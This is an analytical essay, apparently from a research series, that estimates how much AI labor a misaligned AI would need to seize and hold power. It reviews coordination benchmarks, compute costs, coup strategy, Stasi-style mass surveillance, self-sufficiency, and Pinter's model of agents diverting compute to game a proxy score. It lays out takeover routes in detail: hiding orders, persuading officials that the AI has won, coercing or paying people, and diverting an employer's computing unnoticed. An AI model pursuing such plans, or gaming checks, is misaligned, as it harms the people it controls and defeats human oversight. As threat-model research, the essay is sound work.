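Coordination gets harder as a team grows because the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, a thousand form about 500,000, and a million about 500 billion. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents increased the total work that most models completed, but the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from nearly 100% to 73% and that of o3-mini from 95% to 47%. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which tested groups of up to a hundred agents, concluded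 that coordinating 50 or more was largely beyond the models of the time. Leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability even when they shared a job with just one partner, according to research described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*.

Newer models seem to coordinate better. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, scores on 24-hour tasks kept rising as teams grew from one agent to a hundred, though the gains shrank. Coordination is itself an ability, so a model that improves at it will get more out of the same number of copies. This makes the trade-off between ability and number of copies harder to predict, because a more capable AI would need fewer copies but could also make better use of many.

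### Two hundred attempts at open problems

Mathematics is a good test of repeated tries because proofs can be checked almost perfectly. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularized. He wanted problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. An AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

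Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, usually with larger budgets. Altogether, Astra solved five of the problems at a cost of over $220,000. The original run had cost about $20,000, so spending 11 times as much increased the number of solutions from two to five. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that one of the extra three came from the original run but didn't count because it had cost $405.

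Success varied widely between problems. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced nothing. The first two problems did not need a large workforce. For the other 56, it is hard to tell whether more attempts would help. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would still be an 18% chance of 172 failures in a row. At roughly $1,100 per attempt, about the average so far, 500 attempts at one problem would cost some $550,000. They would very likely solve the problem if the chance is 1%, but could not if it is zero.

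Extra copies partly repeated each other's work. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to one problem contained three distinct arguments, and that both solutions to another were essentially the same.

By October 29, the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Since AI companies disclose little about how many attempts they make, outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more computing. But the results do show that one group can fail in nearly all its attempts at a problem in August, and another group can solve it within weeks.

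### Research without a reliable check

Much of the work in a takeover could not be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work of this kind. The central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers was given to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which could delegate work to further agents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

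The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

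Both agents could have used more labor throughout, but they finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could see how much was left and had instructions encouraging them to use it. Running a hundred agents with the same habits might well have produced more weak papers rather than a better one.

If one of the hundred had been good, somebody would have had to recognize it. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but neither paper deserved acceptance, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewer recognized quality or simply rejected everything. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight. The formula for repeated tries applies only when there is a check that can tell good work from bad.

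The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Rerunning one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures, so they were probably not specific to one model. Newer models may have better judgment. But if an AI attempting a takeover had the same weakness, more copies would help it carry out its plan without improving the plan.

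### How soon a million copies would be running

This is relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a million copies would be running soon after AIs became able to win with that many.

This looks right as a claim about hardware if the model costs about as much to run as GPT-5. A million human-equivalent workers need about 69,000 H100-equivalents at the median rate, or 4% of the capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even at the rate for agents that handle long texts, they would need less than a third of that capacity. Epoch AI's token estimate implies that more than 6 million copies of OpenAI's models were already running at once in 2025. A widely used model could pass a million copies almost as soon as it went on sale, so there might be no gap.

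A model that needed much more computing would take longer to reach a million copies. If the first AI able to win with a million copies needed 100 times as much computing per worker as GPT-5, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run only about 250,000 workers. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity for AI agents recently has, reaching a million would take about 11 months. That is still short by most standards, though perhaps long enough for people to notice what the AI could do.

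The claim is weaker if the million copies have to work together. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that today's fleets of AIs "aren't all working in harmony", though they point out that companies already use groups of parallel agents when they want the best performance. The largest team in the studies above had 1,024 agents, which spent six hours on a single program. A million agents pursuing one plan would be a team about a thousand times larger, and they would also have to hide the work from the people paying for them. A million copies might run for years before they could coordinate secretly at that scale, or the first model able to win with a million copies might already be good at it.

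If ability rises gradually while millions of copies are already running, AIs will become able to take over with a million copies before they can do it with a hundred. The first AI with a real chance of taking over would then need large numbers of copies, and keeping them from cooperating might be enough to stop it. But if extra copies add as little as they did in most of these experiments, the ability needed with a million copies could be only slightly less than the ability needed with a hundred, and a single new generation of models might pass both thresholds.

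## The labor needed to keep control after seizing it

The labor needed to keep control depends on why the AI wants it. An AI that only wanted to stop people from switching it off would need far less labor than one that wanted to govern them. An AI that wanted to do without people would have to run mines, power plants and chip factories.

Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a lot of it. He distinguishes power over people, the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things in general. A researcher who cures cancer gains the second kind of power without taking any from the patients. AI systems could likewise become powerful without disempowering anyone, so a further argument is needed to show that they would.

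Bales describes three ways people could lose power. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization, which is closest to what people usually mean by a takeover.

These categories describe what people lose, but causing the same loss could take very different amounts of AI labor. For example, AI systems could disenfranchise humanity by blocking a few important human decisions, by ruling through existing governments and companies, or by replacing human society.

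### Blocking human decisions

Bales suggests that an AI might remove the threat people pose to it just by restricting their access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. The technologies most dangerous to the AI would be those that let people shut it down or build a rival, and most people have no access to either kind.

Suppose that a million people have such access, including AI researchers, chip engineers, data center staff, military officers and senior officials. Assigning one human-equivalent AI worker to watch each of them would take about 69,000 H100-equivalents, at the median rate of roughly 15 workers per chip. Assigning one worker to every ten people would take 6,900 H100-equivalents. The million is a guess, but even watching ten million people one-to-one would take less than half of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

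The AI also has to stop prohibited activity as well as detect it. To shut down an illegal laboratory, for example, it would need people or robots to send, as a government sends police, or a threat that people believed.

Whether blocking would be enough depends on the AI's goals. Bales distinguishes narrow goals, which are limited in time and scale, from broad ones, which cover long periods and huge resources. An AI with a narrow goal would have little reason to shape civilization. An AI that pursued a broad goal as far as possible might treat even minor interference as a threat. It would then have to block more and more decisions, until it was in effect governing. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals.

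He also imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way. People might even have weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. Humanity would have lost nearly all its influence over civilization as a whole, yet the AI systems would spend almost no labor controlling people.

### Ruling through existing institutions

After a coup, most civil servants keep doing their jobs. They collect taxes and pay pensions for the new government much as they did for the old one, so the plotters need only replace or win over the people at the top. An AI could take over in the same way and leave nearly all the work of government to the people who already do it.

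If a misaligned AI used 1,000 AI workers to direct and check each of about 200 national governments, it would need 200,000 workers, or about 14,000 H100-equivalents. Adding 100 workers for each of 2,000 large companies would double that to 400,000 workers. This is fewer than the million workers in the blocking example because an AI that people obey can have them watch each other.

These estimates assume that people keep obeying, and research on coups gives one reason they might. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He found that successful plotters tended to be those who could make themselves look in control and certain to win.

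Singh explains this with a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers want to be on the winning side, and the side that most of them join wins, so a coup succeeds if they all expect it to and fails if they all expect it to fail. An officer can't easily tell during a coup which will happen, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes how dangerous it is to choose the wrong side. According to a review in Australian Outlook, plotters therefore try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact."

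If the outcome depends on who people expect to win, the labor needed may depend little on the size of the army. A few well-placed people with control of communications might be enough, and AI systems that persuade better than expert debaters might be good at convincing people that the AI had won. Once people believed this, each of them would have a reason to obey, even if nearly everyone wished the AI had lost.

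This might not work for an AI. Singh found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and an AI has no rank, so it would need a general to act for it or would have to impersonate one. An officer who gives in to a rival general can usually expect to survive and perhaps keep his job. If officers thought that an AI would eventually kill them, giving in would no longer be the safe choice, even if they expected the AI to win.

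Coups can fail even when high-ranking officials take part. The Soviet coup of August 1991, to which Singh devotes a chapter, included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, but it collapsed within three days.

An AI could avoid some of this resistance by hiding that the orders came from it. Officials would then obey for the same reasons as before. But the AI would have to keep the secret from people who dealt with its orders every day, and it could not order anything that would make them suspicious.

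A misaligned AI could also pay people to work for it. Bales points out that countries often benefit from each other's labor through trade because war harms even the winner. If an AI used force, people would probably retaliate with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled. Paying them might therefore be the better strategy, and it would reduce the labor needed for supervision, since people who want to keep a job need less watching than people who want to escape. Bales adds that this makes it harder to show that AI would disempower people, because anyone arguing that it would must then explain why working for an AI would leave people without power.

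If many officials refused to work for the AI, it would have to do their jobs itself. Governments employ hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them had desk jobs and a tenth refused, the AI would need 10 million more workers, which would take about 690,000 H100-equivalents to run. If all 100 million refused, it would need 6.9 million H100-equivalents, over 40% of those operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The labor needed to rule through institutions therefore depends much more on how many people obey than on how many AI workers are needed to direct them.

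Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and other supporters, who could bring them down by refusing to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could make such refusals much less important, because a ruler no longer needs these people's consent if AI systems can do their work. The argument is mainly about a small group of people using AI to seize power, but it applies at least as well to an AI that rules for itself.

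The argument also implies that an AI ruler could choose how much to depend on people. Each official it replaced would make it less vulnerable to disobedience but add to the number of AI workers it had to run. Replacing desk workers would add fairly little to that number. Soldiers and police officers are harder to replace because their work is also physical, so the AI would need either robots or people willing to use force for it.

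A commenter on the essay thinks that a human-led coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power. The human leader would have to trust the AIs to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to control them. If the AIs turned on the leader, they would take over a government that AI already ran, along with the computing power needed to keep running it. Keeping control would need little labor beyond what the leader had already provided.

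### Watching a whole population

An AI that doubted people's obedience might try to watch all of them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, came closer to this than almost any other organization. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the German authority that kept the Stasi's files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, so there was one full-time employee for every 176 people. At the same ratios, watching 8 billion people would take about 45 million employees, or 140 million workers including informers.

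The 45 million figure is a poor measure of the desk work involved. Stasi staff read mail and listened to conversations, but they also broke into homes, intimidated dissidents and investigated crimes. The ministry had its own regiment to guard buildings and a department for foreign espionage. An estimate of only the cognitive labor of watching people would therefore exclude part of the 45 million. On the other hand, the figure leaves out members of the ordinary police, the army and the ruling party, all of which the Stasi could rely on.

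Much of the labor in Stasi mail surveillance went into reading. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, Stasi employees in postal uniforms checked all the mail at 15 sorting offices against set criteria. From the 1970s, the Stasi increasingly used machines to open and reseal letters, but people still had to read them. AI could do the reading much more cheaply.

Another estimate of the labor starts from the number of words an AI would have to read. Suppose each person says and writes 15,000 words a day, or about 20,000 tokens. For 8 billion people, that is 160 trillion tokens a day, more than eight times what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's models wrote in 2025. If reading a token took as much computing as writing one, this would be the daily work of about 59 million workers. But reading takes less computing because a model can process many words of a text at once.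 If it took a tenth as much, the AI would need about 6 million workers.

The AI would also have to think about what it read. If it flagged 1% of people each day and wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning about each, that would add 1.6 trillion tokens a day, or about 600,000 workers. It could save most of the compute needed for reading by having a much smaller model go through everything first, as the postal staff did with letters.

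| Way of counting | Human-equivalent workers | H100-equivalents at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi employees, scaled to the world | 45 million | 3.1 million |
| Stasi employees and informers, scaled to the world | 140 million | 9.6 million |
| AI reads everything, at the same cost as writing | 60 million | 4.1 million |
| AI reads everything, at a tenth of that cost | 6.5 million | 450,000 |
| A model a hundred times cheaper does the reading | 650,000 | 45,000 |

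The last three rows leave out how the AI would collect people's words. It would need access to billions of phones and computers, and many people spend much of the day away from any microphone. People would also learn to be careful about what they said, as they did in East Germany, and the AI would have to guess what they meant.

False alarms could add much more labor. Suppose that one person in 100,000 is organizing resistance, which is 80,000 people worldwide. An AI that flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 72,000 organizers and 80 million other people. The estimate above allows 20,000 tokens of thought for each flagged person, which is less than four minutes of a worker's day. If each case took an hour, the AI would need 10 million workers for this alone. Flagging people more accurately would reduce the labor far more than reading more efficiently would.

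The Stasi also had to watch its own employees. The historian Jens Gieseke describes several departments that did this, including one with 50 officers who could work undercover against their colleagues. In 1957, the Stasi punished 18% of its staff and dismissed half of those. The rate fell to about 3% a year from the late 1960s. An AI whose copies shared its goals would need to supervise them less, but one that used other companies' models, or people, would need some workers to check on the rest.

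Watching people does not ensure that they obey. The Stasi seems to have been quite well disciplined in 1988 and 1989, when it punished less than 2% of its staff a year, although Gieseke warns that such figures give only a rough impression. Yet activists occupied its offices in Erfurt on December 4, 1989, and a crowd stormed its Berlin headquarters on January 15, 1990. The Stasi knew a lot about the population, but to keep control it also needed a government that was willing to use force and people who expected that government to last.

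An AI might be more determined to keep control than the Stasi was. One former Stasi officer recalled that the ministry relied more and more on material rewards as the system weakened, whereas copies of an AI would not need salaries or promotions. But if the AI depended on people to make arrests or keep the electricity on, those people could lose confidence as the Stasi's officers did.

### Running the world without people

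The most demanding form of control would be to replace human society. According to *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), this would require a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need both the ability and the physical equipment to do so. For instance, if people still maintained the power plants, AI systems that knew how to do that work might not be able to build enough robots in time.

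To avoid shutting down, the AIs would first have to maintain, repair and eventually replace power plants, buildings and chips. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects them to run out of improvements eventually. To keep growing, they would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. Over longer periods they would also have to find new materials and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

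Cotra thinks that a misaligned AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive after killing everyone. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI will reach this point. Cotra calls it "a pretty late milestone" compared with others that matter, but thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

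Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently do the work that sustains the world's AI systems. As a rough estimate of what replacing them would take, if there were 30 million and half of their work was cognitive, AI would have to do the cognitive work of 15 million people, which would require about a million H100-equivalents. Controlling robots for the other half might take another million. The total of about 2 million is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025 but only an eighth of what was operating worldwide.

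The estimate includes only the people who keep AI running and leaves out the research needed to build robots that can do these jobs. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said it was hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Chip factories need chemicals and machine parts, their suppliers need supplies of their own, and somebody has to transport it all.

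Robot bodies would be a tighter limit than computing power. If manufacturers now made 10,000 humanoid robots a year and doubled their output annually, they would take ten years to reach about 10 million a year. Lee thinks today's robots are also too clumsy and break too often. He gives the example of sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier but still haven't, perhaps because they need too much maintenance to be very profitable. Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is more likely their software, in which case better AI would make the existing bodies much more useful.

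Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know how to deal with the problems of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn them by trial and error. An AI would do best to keep the workers if Lee is right, but if Cotra is right, it could replace them by using a lot of cognitive labor, though some of the experiments would still take time.

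### Relying on people in the meantime

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that human infrastructure would be enough for an AI to start with. The AI could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or use DNA synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from people.

It seems that an AI could take over before it was self-sufficient, and Cotra also thinks that an AI might rule while it still depended on people. But most industrial machines need people to bring materials, clear jams and replace parts, so an AI that relied on human infrastructure would also rely on the people who run it. It would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them, and so would need the labor of ruling through institutions until it could replace them.

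Cotra and Lee discuss a scenario in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. The AI would supply the expertise, and the people would supply only physical labor. Cotra suggests that a thousand people might be enough if there were also millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because small tasks that robots can't do are spread all over the world. For example, if a mine in Chile produces something the AI needs, somebody has to be there.

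An AI would need much less labor to keep control if it depended on fewer people. Cotra notes that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could manage with a few people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly. Assigning ten AI workers to each of a thousand people would take 10,000 workers, or about 690 H100-equivalents. If the AI depended on 30 million people, assigning just one worker to each would take about 2 million H100-equivalents, and the people would have far more power to resist by stopping work together.

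Bales suggests that an AI might want power over people only while it is in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs their labor or fears what they might do. A much more capable AI might neither need human workers nor fear them, and so have no reason to use labor to control them. People would not necessarily be safe, because the AI could still take the land, energy and materials they need to live. But it would then put its labor into its own industry, and very little into government or surveillance.

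The total labor of keeping control would depend largely on how long an AI stayed in that zone. Suppose it needed 7 million workers to watch and direct people, close to the estimate in which AI reads everything at a tenth of the cost of writing. It would use 14 million worker-years if it became self-sufficient in two years, and 350 million if that took 50 years. Over the longer period it would also have to replace its chips many times, and people would still be running some of the factories that made them.

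## Why the price of AI labor limits employers more than a takeover attempt

Seven million AI workers, which on one estimate could watch and direct the world's population, would be expensive to hire. An employer uses AI for a job when it costs less than a person. In its simplest form, the test is

price per token × tokens per hour of work < hourly wage

where an hour of work means what a person gets done in an hour. Wage parity is the point where the two sides are equal. Epoch AI gave an example in 2025. A software engineer who spends an hour debugging some code might earn $50 to $100 for it. GPT-5 would need 100,000 to 1 million tokens for the same job, which costs $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. AI passes the test easily here.

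AI labor is less likely to save employers money where wages are low. At $10 per million tokens, an employer who pays $50 an hour breaks even if the AI needs 5 million tokens per hour of work. An employer who pays $2 an hour, a common wage in poorer countries, breaks even at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5 often needed more than that.

The formula also leaves out some costs. Developers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as the tokens it writes, and somebody has to check the results. If half of the attempts fail, each success costs twice as much. A low price also doesn't help an employer if the work isn't good enough. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

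### Why employers have to pass the test job by job

To replace people across the whole economy, employers would have to compare AI with human workers separately for each kind of work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every job if it gets enough computing power, but the amount it needs depends on the kind of work. Chips that do one job can't do another at the same time, so employers will leave work to people if the chips would earn more elsewhere, even when AI could do it. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, literature and judicial work could be examples, since the economy could keep growing without more of them.

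Most jobs also mix tasks that pass the test with tasks that fail it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said that AI now did work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. AI has taken over many tasks, but that doesn't mean a fifth of jobs have disappeared.

Whether AI or people are cheaper can change even within a single task. METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. An employer would use AI as long as AI could find improvements for less than that, then switch to people.

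A takeover attempt does not have to pass any of these tests. It needs a certain total amount of labor, once, and the return is control of the world rather than a saving on wages. Suppose an AI hacker cost $1,000 an hour. This would be a bad deal for a company that could hire an equally good person for $100 an hour. But a misaligned AI can't advertise for people to help it take over, so it might use the more expensive hacker if it had the money. It also needs only the kinds of work in its plan. If AI remained too expensive for running hotels, hotels would keep their human staff, but this would hardly affect the attempt.

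The AI still has to get enough labor in total, so it is limited by its budget, though not by wages. Holding control would take labor every year rather than once, but an AI already in power probably wouldn't pay market prices for it.

Wage parity can also matter indirectly. In Karnofsky's and Greenblatt's scenarios, AI systems become numerous because businesses deploy them everywhere, and businesses will do that only where AI costs no more than human workers for the same work. If AI stayed too expensive for most jobs, developers would have less reason to build the chips for hundreds of millions of copies. The price of AI labor therefore limits a takeover that depends on AI already doing much of the world's work, but it has much less effect on one that needs a thousand workers.

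### The bill at market prices

Epoch AI's range of $1 to $10 an hour comes to $2,000 to $20,000 per worker over a 2,000-hour year. Its median estimate of 2.7 million tokens per worker per day works out to about 340,000 tokens an hour over an eight-hour day, which costs about $3.40.

| Human-equivalent workers for one year | At $1 an hour | At $3.40 an hour | At $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $680,000 | $2 million |
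| 1,000 | $2 million | $6.8 million | $20 million |
| 1 million | $2 billion | $6.8 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 million | $20 billion | $68 billion | $200 billion |
| 100 million | $200 billion | $680 billion | $2 trillion |

The price of computing would hardly limit an attempt that needed a thousand AI workers. Even at $10 an hour, they would cost about $20 million a year, which many companies and thousands of individuals could pay. At that rate, Aum Shinrikyo's assets might have bought 10,000 worker-years.

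A million AI workers would cost about as much as a large AI company spends. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. An AI that had escaped onto rented computers would find it very hard to raise that much money without anyone asking where it came from.

A hundred million AI workers would cost up to $2 trillion, around 2% of the world's annual output. Only the largest governments could pay that. The table probably understates the price because it uses posted prices, which apply to customers who buy a small part of the supply. A hundred million workers would need over 40% of the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the buyer would have to outbid the businesses already using them.

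A misaligned AI could try to earn the money by working. If it sold an hour of programming for $50 and the tokens cost $1 to $10, that hour would pay for 5 to 50 hours of AI labor. But such profits would last only while few AIs were selling the same work. In Restrepo's model, wages eventually settle at the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. By then, an AI selling its labor would earn only about enough to pay for its own chips.

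### Whether the cost per hour is falling

The $10 price is from 2025, and the leading models of 2026 can cost more. Mythos, for example, costs about $50 per million output tokens. If it needed as many tokens as GPT-5, an hour of work would cost $5 to $50, and every figure in the table would be five times as high.

But newer models may need fewer tokens. Redwood Research estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. For an engineer who earns $50 to $100 an hour, 3% is $1.50 to $3 an hour. If that is the cost of one attempt and half of the attempts fail, each success costs $3 to $6. Either way, the cost is well within Epoch AI's range.

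Redwood Research also argues that this percentage has not risen as models have improved. Companies' bills have gone up because models now take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. If a model spends a week on work that would take a team months, the bill may be enormous and still be worth paying for the employer.

Estimates of how fast the cost is falling vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price fell by a factor of 13 a year. Both studies look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance, which may mean switching to a newer and smaller model. If the price of an hour of work that cost $1 to $10 in 2025 fell by a factor of 13,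 the same work would cost 8 to 77 cents a year later.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in the price per token. Using 21,024 posted prices, Zhu estimated that the price of a token from an equally capable model fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they replaced. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026.

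Employers pay for finished work, so the price per completed task matters more to them than the price per token. An August version of Zhu's study included a result for the price per task, but Zhu withdrew it in November because the data could not show whether that price had fallen. It rose by about a third a year in one calculation and fell by about as much in another, and neither change was distinguishable from no change. The main problem was that Zhu had only a single measurement, from the summer of 2026, of how many tokens each model used per task, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had found to be the cheapest way to reach some level of performance. Zhu's result is therefore not evidence against Epoch AI's 13-fold decline.

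*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog electronic circuits, helps explain how results can differ so much. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, but a fully correct answer became only somewhat cheaper. On questions that both older and recent models had answered correctly, the median cost of a correct answer fell from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, because cheaper models could now answer them. For any one question, the cost of a correct answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

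The hardest questions were by far the most expensive to answer. The test's 150 answers cost under $3 in total for a score of about 88%, and about $8 for 95%. Gaining the last 3.5 percentage points cost another $20.

Falling prices may do little to help with the hardest steps of a takeover. METR (2026) notes that one can measure the cost of reaching a given score only for a model that can reach it. The rapid price declines describe how quickly an ability becomes cheap after some model has acquired it, so they don't apply to abilities that no model has yet. New abilities also tend to be expensive at first. Epoch AI agrees that training often unlocks new tasks by letting a model make good use of longer outputs, in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued that these costs are a growing burden. A misaligned AI might use cheap older models for routine work, such as reading intercepted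 messages, but it would probably want the newest and most expensive model for planning and research.

How fast the price of AI labor falls matters most for large workforces. At the top of the range, 100 million workers would cost $2 trillion. If the price fell 13-fold a year, they would cost about $12 billion after two years, which a large company could pay. If it fell by 40% a year, they would still cost $720 billion after two years. The rate hardly matters for a thousand workers, because they are already affordable.

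### What diverted computing costs

A misaligned AI running inside a company would not have to pay for the computing it diverted, whatever the market price. The company would lose the work that this computing could otherwise have done, but the AI would take this into account only if it cared about the company's success or feared that somebody would notice the lost work.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), which Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements wrote in a personal capacity, models firms that each have a fixed computing capacity, A. A firm's AI agent uses some of this, a, for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorized task. The agent does value the firm's expected profit, but it also values a "proxy score" that the owner doesn't care about, which it can raise by, for example, passing a test without solving the problem behind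 it. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

The agent keeps diverting capacity until the profit it gives up by diverting one more unit equals the gain in its proxy score:

m(X) × Π<sub>a</sub> = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)

On the left, Π<sub>a</sub> is the profit from one more unit of useful AI work. Diversion by agents across the economy can cause a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income, so the profit is multiplied by m(X), the share firms expect to keep when total diversion is X. On the right, ψ is the weight the agent gives to the proxy score. The gain from another diverted unit shrinks as b grows, and b₀ determines how quickly. If the left side is at least as large as the right when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent can have a goal its owner doesn't share and never act on it.

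Pinter finds that market prices partly restrain diversion. When agents divert a lot of computing, firms have less useful AI work for their employees to build on, so they want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI services make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. This raises Π<sub>a</sub>, so an agent that values profit has more reason to do its job.

The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect. More diversion makes the loss more likely, so firms expect to keep less of their profit and m(X) falls. The agent keeps its proxy score even if the loss happens, so diversion becomes relatively more attractive, which raises the risk further.

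The balance between these effects can allow more than one outcome for the same agents. In a numerical example, Pinter finds that they might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. At 3%, his parameters imply a 14% chance of the common loss, and firms expect to keep 86% of their profits. At 87%, the loss is almost certain, and firms expect to keep about 2%. Ignoring the possible loss, another unit of useful work would earn five times as much at 87% as at 3%, but it would earn only about an eighth as much once the agent accounts for that loss. The 35% outcome is unstable because agents who expected slightly more or less diversion would tend to move toward one of the other two.

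This resembles Singh's account of coups, in which officers join whichever side they expect to win. Agents with unchanged goals could behave well while they expected others to, then divert most of their computing if that expectation changed. But Pinter chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and a loss in his example destroys 99% of human income.

To get more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms. With their central answers as inputs, his model has a single outcome, in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the chance of a common loss in a year is 0.1% to 1.3%. The fear of a common loss adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. But two of the language models' 36 scenarios had loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%, and Pinter could build a case with three outcomes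 by combining values within one response's ranges.

These numbers are very weak evidence about real AI systems. As Pinter points out, the low level of diversion is mostly an input, because he asked the language models how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Nobody has measured how much AI agents value a proxy score compared with their owners' profits, and language models have no special information about it.

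The model also fits takeover less well than it fits cheating on tests. In cheating, each diverted unit of labor adds less to the proxy score than the one before, so it makes sense for an agent to divert a little and stop. Labor for a takeover probably follows nearly the opposite pattern, since half of the necessary labor might achieve nothing, while the last part could bring control of everything. An AI seeking takeover would therefore tend to divert either nothing or as much as it thought it needed, and losing some profit would hardly matter to it compared with gaining control.

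Price discipline would be weak against a small attempt because it works through wages across the whole economy, which diverting the labor of a thousand workers would not change. The agents in Pinter's basic model also act separately. When he lets one controller direct the agents of many firms, it takes into account that diversion lowers wages, which saves its firms money, and that diversion makes a common loss more likely. The controller may divert more or less labor than separate agents would, depending on which effect is stronger. A coordinated takeover attempt would be closer to this version, except that its controller might not care about the firms.

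Owners can respond by checking their agents' work, which Pinter models as spending that lowers ψ. He finds that if all firms check more, useful production and wages rise, but the higher wages make useful AI work less profitable and undo part of the benefit. Moving some spending from extra capacity to checking works better, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production.

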